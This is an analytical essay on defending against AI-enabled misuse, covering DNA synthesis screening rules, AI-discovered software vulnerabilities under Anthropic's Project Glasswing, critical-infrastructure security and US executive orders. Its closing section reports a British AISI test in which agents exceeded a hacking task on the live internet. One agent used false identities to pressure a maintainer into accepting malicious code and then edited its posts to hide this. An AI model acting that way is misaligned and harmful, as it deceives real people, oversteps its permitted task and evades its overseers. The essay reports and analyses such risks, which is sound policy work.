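The 50-base minimum covers many more orders than a 200-base minimum, but it makes the reviewers' work harder because a shorter sequence is more likely to match something by chance or to occur in a harmless organism as well. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that met the formal definition of concern but posed no known risk (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Under the new policy, NIST will maintain the official list and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it, so suppliers should have to make fewer of these judgements themselves.

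NIST will also write the standards for screening orders and verifying customers, and will test suppliers and their software as an adversary might. These tests are probably the largest improvement on the 2024 framework. Previously, a supplier could say it screened its orders, but a university buying from it had little way of knowing how well.

An academic institution that violates the policy can lose funding immediately and go without federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

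The government is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027. The wait from publication to full effect is much longer than the few months by which open-weight AI models trail closed ones. In that time, NIST has to write standards, build tests and verify screening systems, but the policy makes those duties "subject to the availability of funding".

### What the biologists made of it

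*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises interviews with *Science* in which three American scientists gave the policy qualified approval. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted whether NIST would receive enough money to do so much work in so little time.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that the policy would make DNA harder to misuse and that the government was at least doing something. He found some of the wording vague, thought the 50-base minimum left a gap, and objected that the policy applied only to federally funded researchers. He hoped suppliers would respond by screening all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous sequences. He also expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

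Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins made the broadest criticism. The policy applies only in the United States and concentrates on synthetic DNA, although scientists can alter organisms in many ways without it. It also covers only new benchtop machines. Laboratories already have many older ones, which the government encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital readiness and other pandemic preparations.

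Most of these criticisms are reasons to add measures, and none of the three scientists argued that the government should have done nothing. But Endy doubts whether the policy will work even within its limits. If NIST lacks the staff to verify screening systems, the government will have to delay the requirement or accept weaker evidence.

### Buyers without federal money

A private company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still lawfully buy synthetic DNA from a supplier that screens nobody. Under the policy, officials should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds nothing in the text that would achieve this. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has no such reason and saves money by not screening. A later administration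 could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

Science funding can't solve this form of the weak-supplier problem, because an attacker is unlikely to be spending a federal research grant and can choose his supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those did it correctly, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would meet a working check 72% of the time.

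The plan therefore includes "strategic ambiguity", meaning that it should be hard for a bad actor to find out which suppliers might let an order through. A certification scheme partly undermines this, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers have qualified. Requiring every supplier to screen orders would be more dependable than trying to keep the weak ones secret.

Senator Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would do this for the American market. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill, which Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar co-sponsors, would bind all suppliers, including foreign ones, that sell to American customers, and test them through audits and simulated attacks. The Secretary of Commerce would write the rules. According to Mondaq, the bill would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for trying out new biosecurity tools and require a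 review of federal biosecurity powers, then a plan to fill the gaps.

A related House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills, Congress to pass the combined bill early in 2027, and binding rules to follow within a year. It wants the rules to also cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines, as well as sales to foreign customers.

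The open letter of June 2026 gave this legislation unusually broad support. According to FAI, its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the head of Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. They warned that the lack of knowledge that has historically kept bad actors from biological weapons might "meaningfully erode". Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted that warning three weeks later in a letter to the White House science office.

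A critic of AI licensing might be suspicious of this agreement. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry operates, and large DNA companies may welcome a rule that burdens smaller competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, among the risks of screening policy. But the DNA companies that already screen also have a fair complaint, because careless rivals can undercut them on price. Small suppliers can use open-source screening software, so much of their extra cost will be for staff to review orders.

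### Britain, Europe and China

Even a law covering every sale to an American would not cover sales between foreign suppliers and foreign customers, and a traveller can bring a pathogen made abroad into the United States. British guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers to screen, but it is voluntary. In January 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported that the British government had promised to consider making screening mandatory, and that the European Commission had included screening in a broader biotechnology bill. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the bill before it becomes law.

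China controls materials partly through its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021. The law requires buyers to register listed equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace them, and it forbids individuals to buy or possess them. This is stricter than the American policy, which does not restrict private individuals. But the law does not set out a procedure for screening orders for genetic sequences. Some of the screening in China is voluntary. GenScript, a large supplier with factories there and a member of the international industry consortium, screens orders voluntarily.

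Hopkins suggests that the American market could spread screening without a treaty. If foreign companies must screen to sell to Americans, many may find it easier to screen everyone. That is plausible for large exporters but not for a small company that serves only its own country. The effect would be much stronger under the Cotton–Klobuchar bill than under the current policy, because the bill covers the whole American market.

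### Laboratories and stored pathogens

Screening DNA orders would not stop a scientist who already works with a pathogen and so doesn't need to order its DNA. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, infecting 22 people and killing five. About 32,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was a researcher at an army laboratory with lawful access to anthrax, though he died before any trial.

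American controls on stored pathogens grew out of scares such as one in 1995, when an Ohio man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by post. Possessing the bacteria was not itself a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous agents, and after the anthrax letters it extended them to possession. A laboratory must now register with the federal government before it holds any agent on an official list. The FBI checks the background of each person with access, and inspectors examine the laboratory's security. These rules in effect license a laboratory and its staff, and they apply regardless of who funds the research.

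A background check can exclude people with certain criminal records or links to terrorism, but it can't predict whether a trusted employee will later misuse the materials. Laboratories can reduce that risk by limiting how many people have access and keeping exact inventories. They also have to guard against mistakes. For years the Defense Department sent out anthrax samples it believed were dead, but some contained live bacteria.

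Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* lists those shipments among several failures to control biological materials in transit. Border agents can seize suspicious samples but have no standard procedure for identifying them. Engineered genetic material may look like any other tube of clear liquid, so agents who rely on labels and appearance will often miss it. Officials have also discovered unlicensed laboratories inside the country only by accident.

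A government policy dated 20 July 2026 also forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but the new policy can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must assess all their research in the field, including projects nobody had considered risky.

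A biologist may therefore have to submit a study of a harmless organism for review, while an AI developer may train a model that gives advice on biology without permission. The research policy is still useful if it prevents one serious accident, but like the screening policy, it depends largely on federal funding, so it has less power over a company that funds its own laboratory.

### Finding an outbreak and treating people

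If all these controls fail, the damage depends on how soon doctors notice the outbreak and how well they can contain it. When cases double every five days, an outbreak grows about eighteenfold in three weeks, so detecting it three weeks earlier would let health officials start tracing contacts when, say, 100 people were infected instead of 1,800.

Ordinary tests look for a particular disease, so they can miss one that nobody expects. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water from an airport, and can detect an unfamiliar pathogen. Recognising a dangerous sequence among millions of harmless ones is difficult, but AI may help. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to such uses as to the threat. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both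 natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire, but this is the company's description of its own product.

Detection also helps investigators find out who was responsible, which may deter an attacker who expects to survive. Methods for tracing a pathogen to its source have improved since the anthrax letters, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, warns that the country is not fully ready to trace another attack, and that AI could help design agents that existing methods can't trace.

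Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut that time to 100 days. That would require factories, trial sites and prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses to be ready before anyone knew which virus would cause the next outbreak.

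Developing medicines faster would not solve the problem of distributing them. IFP expects national approvals and public attitudes to delay any medicine meant for billions of people, in some cases for years. If an attack came soon, it says, the response would look much like the one to COVID-19, with lockdowns while each population waited for the medicine. IFP therefore wants to use DNA screening to gain time to build better defences.

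Gronvall would put more of the effort into defences such as vaccines and well-prepared hospitals. Screening costs far less and could prevent an attack, but these defences also help in natural pandemics, which will happen anyway.

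## Securing software and critical infrastructure

A software company can write a patch for a flaw in days, much faster than anyone can develop a vaccine, but the patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. Defence against AI-assisted hacking therefore depends on how fast people fix flaws as well as how fast they find them.

### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in its settings, that lets someone do what the owner meant to prevent. Anthropic (2026) lists a simple one in OpenSC, a program for using smart cards. OpenSC set aside 32 bytes of memory for a piece of data but did not check the data's length before copying it in, so anything longer would overwrite adjacent memory. An exploit is a program, or a series of steps, that uses such a mistake to give an attacker something useful, such as control of the machine. A patch is a change to the code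 that removes the mistake, which in this case takes little more than checking the length.

In a process called disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability normally tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes the details later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's usual timetable, in which researchers publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out within that time. Publishing too early helps attackers exploit an unpatched flaw, but waiting too long leaves users unaware of a danger that somebody else may already have found.

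An AI model that finds vulnerabilities well helps both attackers and defenders, because they do mostly the same work. Both read the program, guess where it might fail and test the guess. Defenders often write a working exploit too, since that is the surest way to convince a busy maintainer that the flaw matters. Safeguards that stop a model from writing exploits therefore also hinder defenders, and Anthropic lets verified professionals use its models without some of those safeguards. Even a patch can help an attacker, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox's fixes in Epoch AI's experiment.

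### When both sides get better tools

Defenders have several advantages. A company has the source code of its own products, while an outsider may have only the finished program, which is much harder to read. An AI developer can give defenders a new model before it goes on sale. Only the maintainer can authorize changes to the official version, so one good patch can protect millions of users.

An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed or not yet repaired. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this is a particular problem for critical infrastructure, where software can go unpatched for years or decades. Some systems must run continuously, so operators cannot easily stop them to install an update. Others use software from a company that no longer exists, or need an old program because newer ones do not work with the rest of the equipment.

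Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple model of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, more investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low, but favours defenders once it is high enough.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side has the same chance p of finding any one of them, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and the defender does not, which has a chance of p(1 − p) if the two searches are independent. The chance that he ends up with at least one usable flaw is

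1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

At first, better tools for finding flaws help attackers, because each side mostly finds flaws the other has not seen. Later, defenders find nearly all the flaws, leaving little to exploit. If this account is right, AI could make software much less safe for some years and then much safer than it is now.

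The calculation assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a fraction f, the attacker's chance for each flaw becomes p(1 − fp). When f is one half or less, this chance keeps rising as both sides find more flaws, so the defenders never reach the safer period. If both sides find 99% of flaws and the defenders fix half of those they find, the attacker has a usable flaw 99.9% of the time. Better discovery without better repair would then harm defenders if attackers got the same tools.

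Attackers and defenders who search for flaws with AI may also tend to find the same ones. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). When searches overlap in this way, patching quickly removes the flaws an attacker's AI is most likely to find, but patching slowly is risky because a flaw reported in confidence may not stay secret for long. OpenSSH's developers now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

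*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that an overall verdict on whether attackers or defenders are winning may not be much use to policymakers, and that the aim should be to shift the balance towards defence wherever it now stands. The balance also differs between organisations. A hospital that uses a big company's products benefits from that company's security work, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that such customers often run enough custom software and unusual equipment to need their own security spending.

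A head start for the defender makes the attacker much less likely to have a usable flaw. If the defender finds and fixes 90% of flaws before the attacker can find more than 10%, the attacker has one about 10% of the time, compared with 61% when both find 10%. Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start in 2026.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The partners build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release but expected models of similar ability to be widely available soon. It believed that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

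By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These are the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic was withholding most details until users had installed the patches.

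More is public about the open-source part of the project. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and much of it depends on volunteers. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produces a candidate, which is a crash or a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainers then have to write, test and release a patch.

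Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, recorded the early totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. He noted that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to the maintainers, not made public. Anthropic last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
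| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled between the two dates, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because maintainers received more than six new reports for each patch they released. The 90-day period for flaws reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches were for that group, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch in November, although Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates.

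The earlier stages, review and reporting, are slow too. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs have not reached the maintainers because nobody has had time to report them.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day periods had not ended, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overworked. The first reason no longer applies to the older reports. The third was clear from the replies of maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly so that they would have time to design patches. Maintainers were also receiving many poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer who receives 20 of them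 and fixes them one at a time has about 40 weeks of work.

### Doubts about the figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He was also suspicious of the data, which showed that almost nothing had been patched. He objected most to Anthropic asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

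Overloaded maintainers reasonably explain the missing patches, but Schneier is right that outsiders cannot check most of the claims. Anthropic hired the outside firms behind the 94% confirmation rate, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' check, so some may be false alarms. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

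Anthropic publishes a long number computed from the description of each finding it reports or plans to report. Once the details are public, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the description since publishing the number. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed these entries about five months into the project and counted 202 findings that maintainers had fixed and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Not every withdrawal is a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws entries that repeat a known problem or whose wording it has edited. Still, withdrawals outnumbered fixes, which gives Schneier some reason for caution.

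### Why Mozilla was faster

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is nearly three times as many as the maintainers of 281 open-source projects together were known to have patched by 22 May. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla employs engineers who know the program, can decide for themselves what goes into the next version, and can send it to most users automatically.

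Businesses that repair their own code have been quick too. By Anthropic's count, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the company released a tool for the purpose. Restricted access to the best model may therefore have mattered less than having staff to act on the results. If so, funding maintainers might improve security more than another scan would. Anthropic has supported a foundation project that helps maintainers handle bug reports. When it expanded Glasswing, it also promised to shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting patches installed.

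Glasswing showed that a developer can give selected defenders access first, but the advantage was short. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump the same month. Open-weight models usually lag by six to seven months on cyber tasks. If they were that far behind Mythos Preview, anyone could download a comparable model around the end of 2026, with most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still without a known patch.

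### How well AI attacks, and how often attackers succeed

The best public measure of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which Britain's AISI also tested open-weight models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges from beginning to end. The ranges have no active defenders, but this result is still stronger evidence of danger than a long list of bugs, because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

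So far, the number of flaws that attackers are known to use has grown much less than the number that people find. Microsoft fixed around 100 vulnerabilities a month in 2025, but 974 in September 2026, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November. Only one of the November flaws was already under attack. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, cited by Hackaday, roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities received an official number in 2026, and only about 200 of them, or 0.2%, had entered the American government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. CyberScoop quotes a Trend Micro researcher who, by September, had not seen a matching spike in active exploits "yet".

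That is encouraging, but it does not prove that defenders are winning. The list contains only attacks that somebody has noticed, and spies have good reason to stay hidden. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) also shows reported vulnerabilities up 114% on the whole of 2025 and exploits up 70%.

When attackers do act, they can be very quick. In November they soon exploited a flaw in OpenSSH that, on some versions of Linux, let anybody log in to certain accounts by typing a long enough password. One group installed a backdoor that appeared to have been written with AI. CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to install the patch, but it cannot set such a deadline for a private hospital or a town's water company.

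Installing every patch immediately would also cause problems. A bug in a July update made Microsoft 365 fail for about 80% of its customers on 12 and 13 November. The bug had gone unnoticed until the system came under heavier load than in Microsoft's tests. Help Net Security therefore advises companies to try patches on less important machines first. An office can recover from a bad update in a day, but one to a power station's controls could do as much harm as an attack.

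### Power, water and hospitals

Operators of essential services have to assume that some flaw will always remain, and arrange their systems so that an intruder who uses it cannot do much damage. They do this by separating networks, limiting who can reach the controls and keeping a way to run equipment by hand. None of these measures depends on knowing which flaw the attacker will use, or whether AI found it.

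A power or water company usually has an office network for email and billing, and a control network for the small industrial computers, called programmable logic controllers, that operate its pumps, valves and switches. If the two networks are connected, an employee who opens a phishing email can let an attacker reach the controllers. The company can put a firewall between the networks that permits only a few kinds of message, or a device that lets readings out to the office but physically cannot carry commands back in.

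Separation is hard to maintain because managers want live readings and the firm that services the pumps wants to adjust them remotely. Someone with a USB stick can reach even a control network that has no outside connection. That is apparently how Stuxnet, a program researchers discovered in 2010, got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant, where it damaged centrifuges. Computer security therefore includes physical measures such as locked control rooms and blocked USB ports.

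Separation also has to cover everything the service needs. In 2021 criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. They got in with the password to an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. Nobody has shown that they reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline for five days.

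In December 2015 attackers used stolen passwords and remote access to open circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also damaged equipment the companies used to control substations remotely, so engineers drove out and closed the breakers by hand. They restored supply within about six hours. The older, less automated equipment helped, because a substation without hand controls or staff who know how to use them cannot recover that way.

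The same fallback worked on a smaller scale in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. Hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station, and the local water authority switched to manual operation. CISA believed the hackers had probably exploited an internet-connected device with a weak or default password. The attack did not require advanced AI, and changing the password would have cost nothing.

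Hospital networks are harder to divide up because doctors need to see scans, patient records and laboratory results in the same place. Many medical machines also remain in use after support for their software ends. When the WannaCry program spread around the world in May 2017, English hospitals and surgeries cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier. Hospitals can go back to paper records and telephone calls, but they then treat fewer patients and make more mistakes.

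Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes old measures such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough activity logs, because they work even if a patch arrives late. It is hard to get thousands of separate owners to adopt them. American operators of the main power grid must meet security standards and can be fined more than $1 million a day for violations. Water companies face much weaker rules. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check computer security when they inspected water systems. Three states and two water industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

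### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about eight weeks after Glasswing began. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), combines hardening with a voluntary government review of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the order's tasks and deadlines.

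| Task | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending military and national security systems | Defense Department and a committee on national security systems | 2 July |
| Issue security directives to civilian agencies, and help states and infrastructure operators get defensive tools | CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
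| Create a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary review before release | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and others | 1 August |
| Widen a scheme for hiring security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Give priority to prosecuting crimes that use AI to break into computers | Justice Department | None |

The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators CISA should help. These operators are the least likely to have security staff, so the order addresses the right problem.

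The review applies to "covered frontier models", which are defined by hacking ability instead of training compute. The director of the NSA uses the secret test to decide which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before an early release like Glasswing, and the public may wait longer. A month is long enough to learn a lot about what a model can do but, judging by Glasswing, far too short to fix most of the security flaws it finds.

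Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but not their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

The order also came with no money. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning funds that Congress provides. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year, and that it was unclear who would pay for the tools promised to states and local authorities.

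### What agencies have delivered

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline. It was to rely on the government's existing powers and resources. The White House claimed that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but did not say how many.

Reports go into a system at Carnegie Mellon University, where software and staff check them, remove duplicates and pass them to whoever can fix the problem. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that Gold Eagle is supposed to get confirmed information to software vendors and system operators faster. This would address the weak stage in the Glasswing figures, provided maintainers have time to act on the information.

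A month after the launch, security specialists were doubtful. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, as saying that the Carnegie Mellon team could not fund enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait there for weeks or months. She also thought that a central store of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor saw no need for the project because private groups were already doing the work, and he wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard had started their own schemes.

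Some of the same people thought the government could usefully tell developers which flaws to fix first, because it knows more than any software company about what foreign hackers are trying to attack. It could also advise factories and utilities that can't install a patch about other ways to reduce the danger. Moussouris urged officials to record how long repairs take now, because without that baseline nobody could tell whether Gold Eagle had helped.

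Companies may also have hesitated to take part for legal reasons. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that the main legal protections for firms that share security information were authorised only until 30 September.

Officials finished the review framework by the beginning of August, roughly on time, but kept it confidential. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or name the companies that took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. Without seeing the standard or the results, outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever led a company to change or delay a model.

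CISA, which is responsible for much of the practical work under the order, has lost influence as well as staff. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency had no visible part in the new AI task force the White House set up that autumn. Later that month, two House members introduced a bill for standards on using AI to defend critical infrastructure. Those standards would also be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

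European bank supervisors have been more demanding. The European Central Bank gave the largest banks in the eurozone until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A supervisor can demand this of the hundred or so large banks it already inspects. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and no federal agency supervises their computer security as closely.

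## Which threats each policy reaches

A small water company with no security staff might face a teenager with a chatbot account or a foreign intelligence service, and a policy that stops one may do nothing about the other. The table below compares how each policy addresses five threats, using the links of the chain from training to recovery. "AI control" covers licences, moratoriums and bans.

| Threat | Policy | Link cut | The cut holds if | What gets past it | Reach |
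|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker, hosted model | AI control | Access and planning, through licence conditions | The company can recognise misuse | Innocent-looking requests; a switch to an open-weight model | Fair |
| | Hardening | Materials or entry | He needs something that others guard | A careless supplier; an unpatched target | Good for pathogens, fair for hacking |
| Criminal group, open-weight model | AI control | Release of later models | Every country with capable developers joins in | Copies the group already has | Poor |
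| | Hardening | Materials or entry; recovery | Defenders act before the group does | Schools and small firms without security staff | Fair |
| Hostile state with its own developers | AI control | Training, by treaty or chip controls | The state admits inspectors or cannot get chips | Secret sites; home-made chips | Poor without a treaty |
| | Hardening | Entry and recovery | Services can run with their networks cut | State laboratories; patient spies | Fair for hacking, poor for pathogens |
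| AI system that escapes control in testing | AI control | Training and internal testing | Inspectors know what containment is enough | Mistakes in the set-up, including the inspectors' own | Good, if the licence covers testing |
| | Hardening | Entry | Outsiders check what strangers send them | One careless outsider | Fair |
| System far more capable than any defender | AI control | Training | Nobody anywhere builds it | One secret project | Good while it lasts |
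| | Hardening | Perhaps none | Some barrier holds against any planner | Routes that nobody foresaw | Unknown, probably poor |

### Three human attackers

Licensing can do most against a lone attacker who depends on a hosted model, because the authority can require the company to check its customers and close suspicious accounts. But the attacker can hide his purpose by splitting the work into separate requests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing attacker who asks a model to find employees' personal details on social media and, separately, to write each of them a friendly email. The criminal purpose appears only in the program that combines these steps, which the model has no access to. Judging the attacker's intentions would require much more information about him, such as his search history, and that data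 would itself be worth stealing.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that email filters and safer browsers protect people better than a model's refusals do. Their argument is convincing for phishing but less so for biology, because a request for help making a known virus more contagious reveals its purpose in a single message. A lone attacker, who has no colleagues to ask, may also gain more from such help than a group would. Licence conditions are therefore worth having against lone attackers until open-weight models match hosted ones, which has recently taken six or seven months for hacking.

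Once a criminal group has downloaded an open-weight model, an authority can do nothing about that copy. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that some developers leave out safeguards altogether to preserve the model's quality. Hardening does reach the group, but mostly by diverting it to easier targets. A hospital with tested backups has less reason to pay a ransom, so criminals who want money may attack a school instead. The hospital is safer, but the country gains much less until the school has backups too. Insurance or compensation for victims of AI-written scams, which the same article suggests, would spread the losses but leave the criminals their profits.

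A hostile state with its own developers doesn't need a licence from another government. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even the high cost of training the best models insignificant for a state, and in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they expect states to match frontier capabilities within months. Checks on DNA orders wouldn't stop such a state either, because it can make its own DNA and employ its own virologists. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for hardening gives little guidance on this threat because they leave military AI out of their analysis.

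Hardening can still reduce what a state gains by attacking. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how early Cold War American war plans leaned much more towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis than later plans did. Submarines that an enemy could not find made a first strike far less attractive, because their crews could retaliate. Similarly, an enemy gains less by attacking a power grid that engineers can restart in a day. But some protection looks like preparation for war. As Bostrom notes, enough missiles in hardened silos to guarantee retaliation may also be enough to destroy the other side's missiles. Backup generators don't have this drawback, but a government that collects thousands of unpatched software flaws for its own defence could also use them to attack.

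### The British test runs of July 2026

An AI system that escapes control during testing has no criminal or foreign government behind it. The Hugging Face break-in was one such case, and another occurred two weeks later in the research systems of AISI, the British government's testing body. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents exceeded their task and acted on the live internet, in some cases against real people. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

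Mythos 5 exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did in their 44 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Elsewhere, a member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious opened it on an isolated system made for the purpose.

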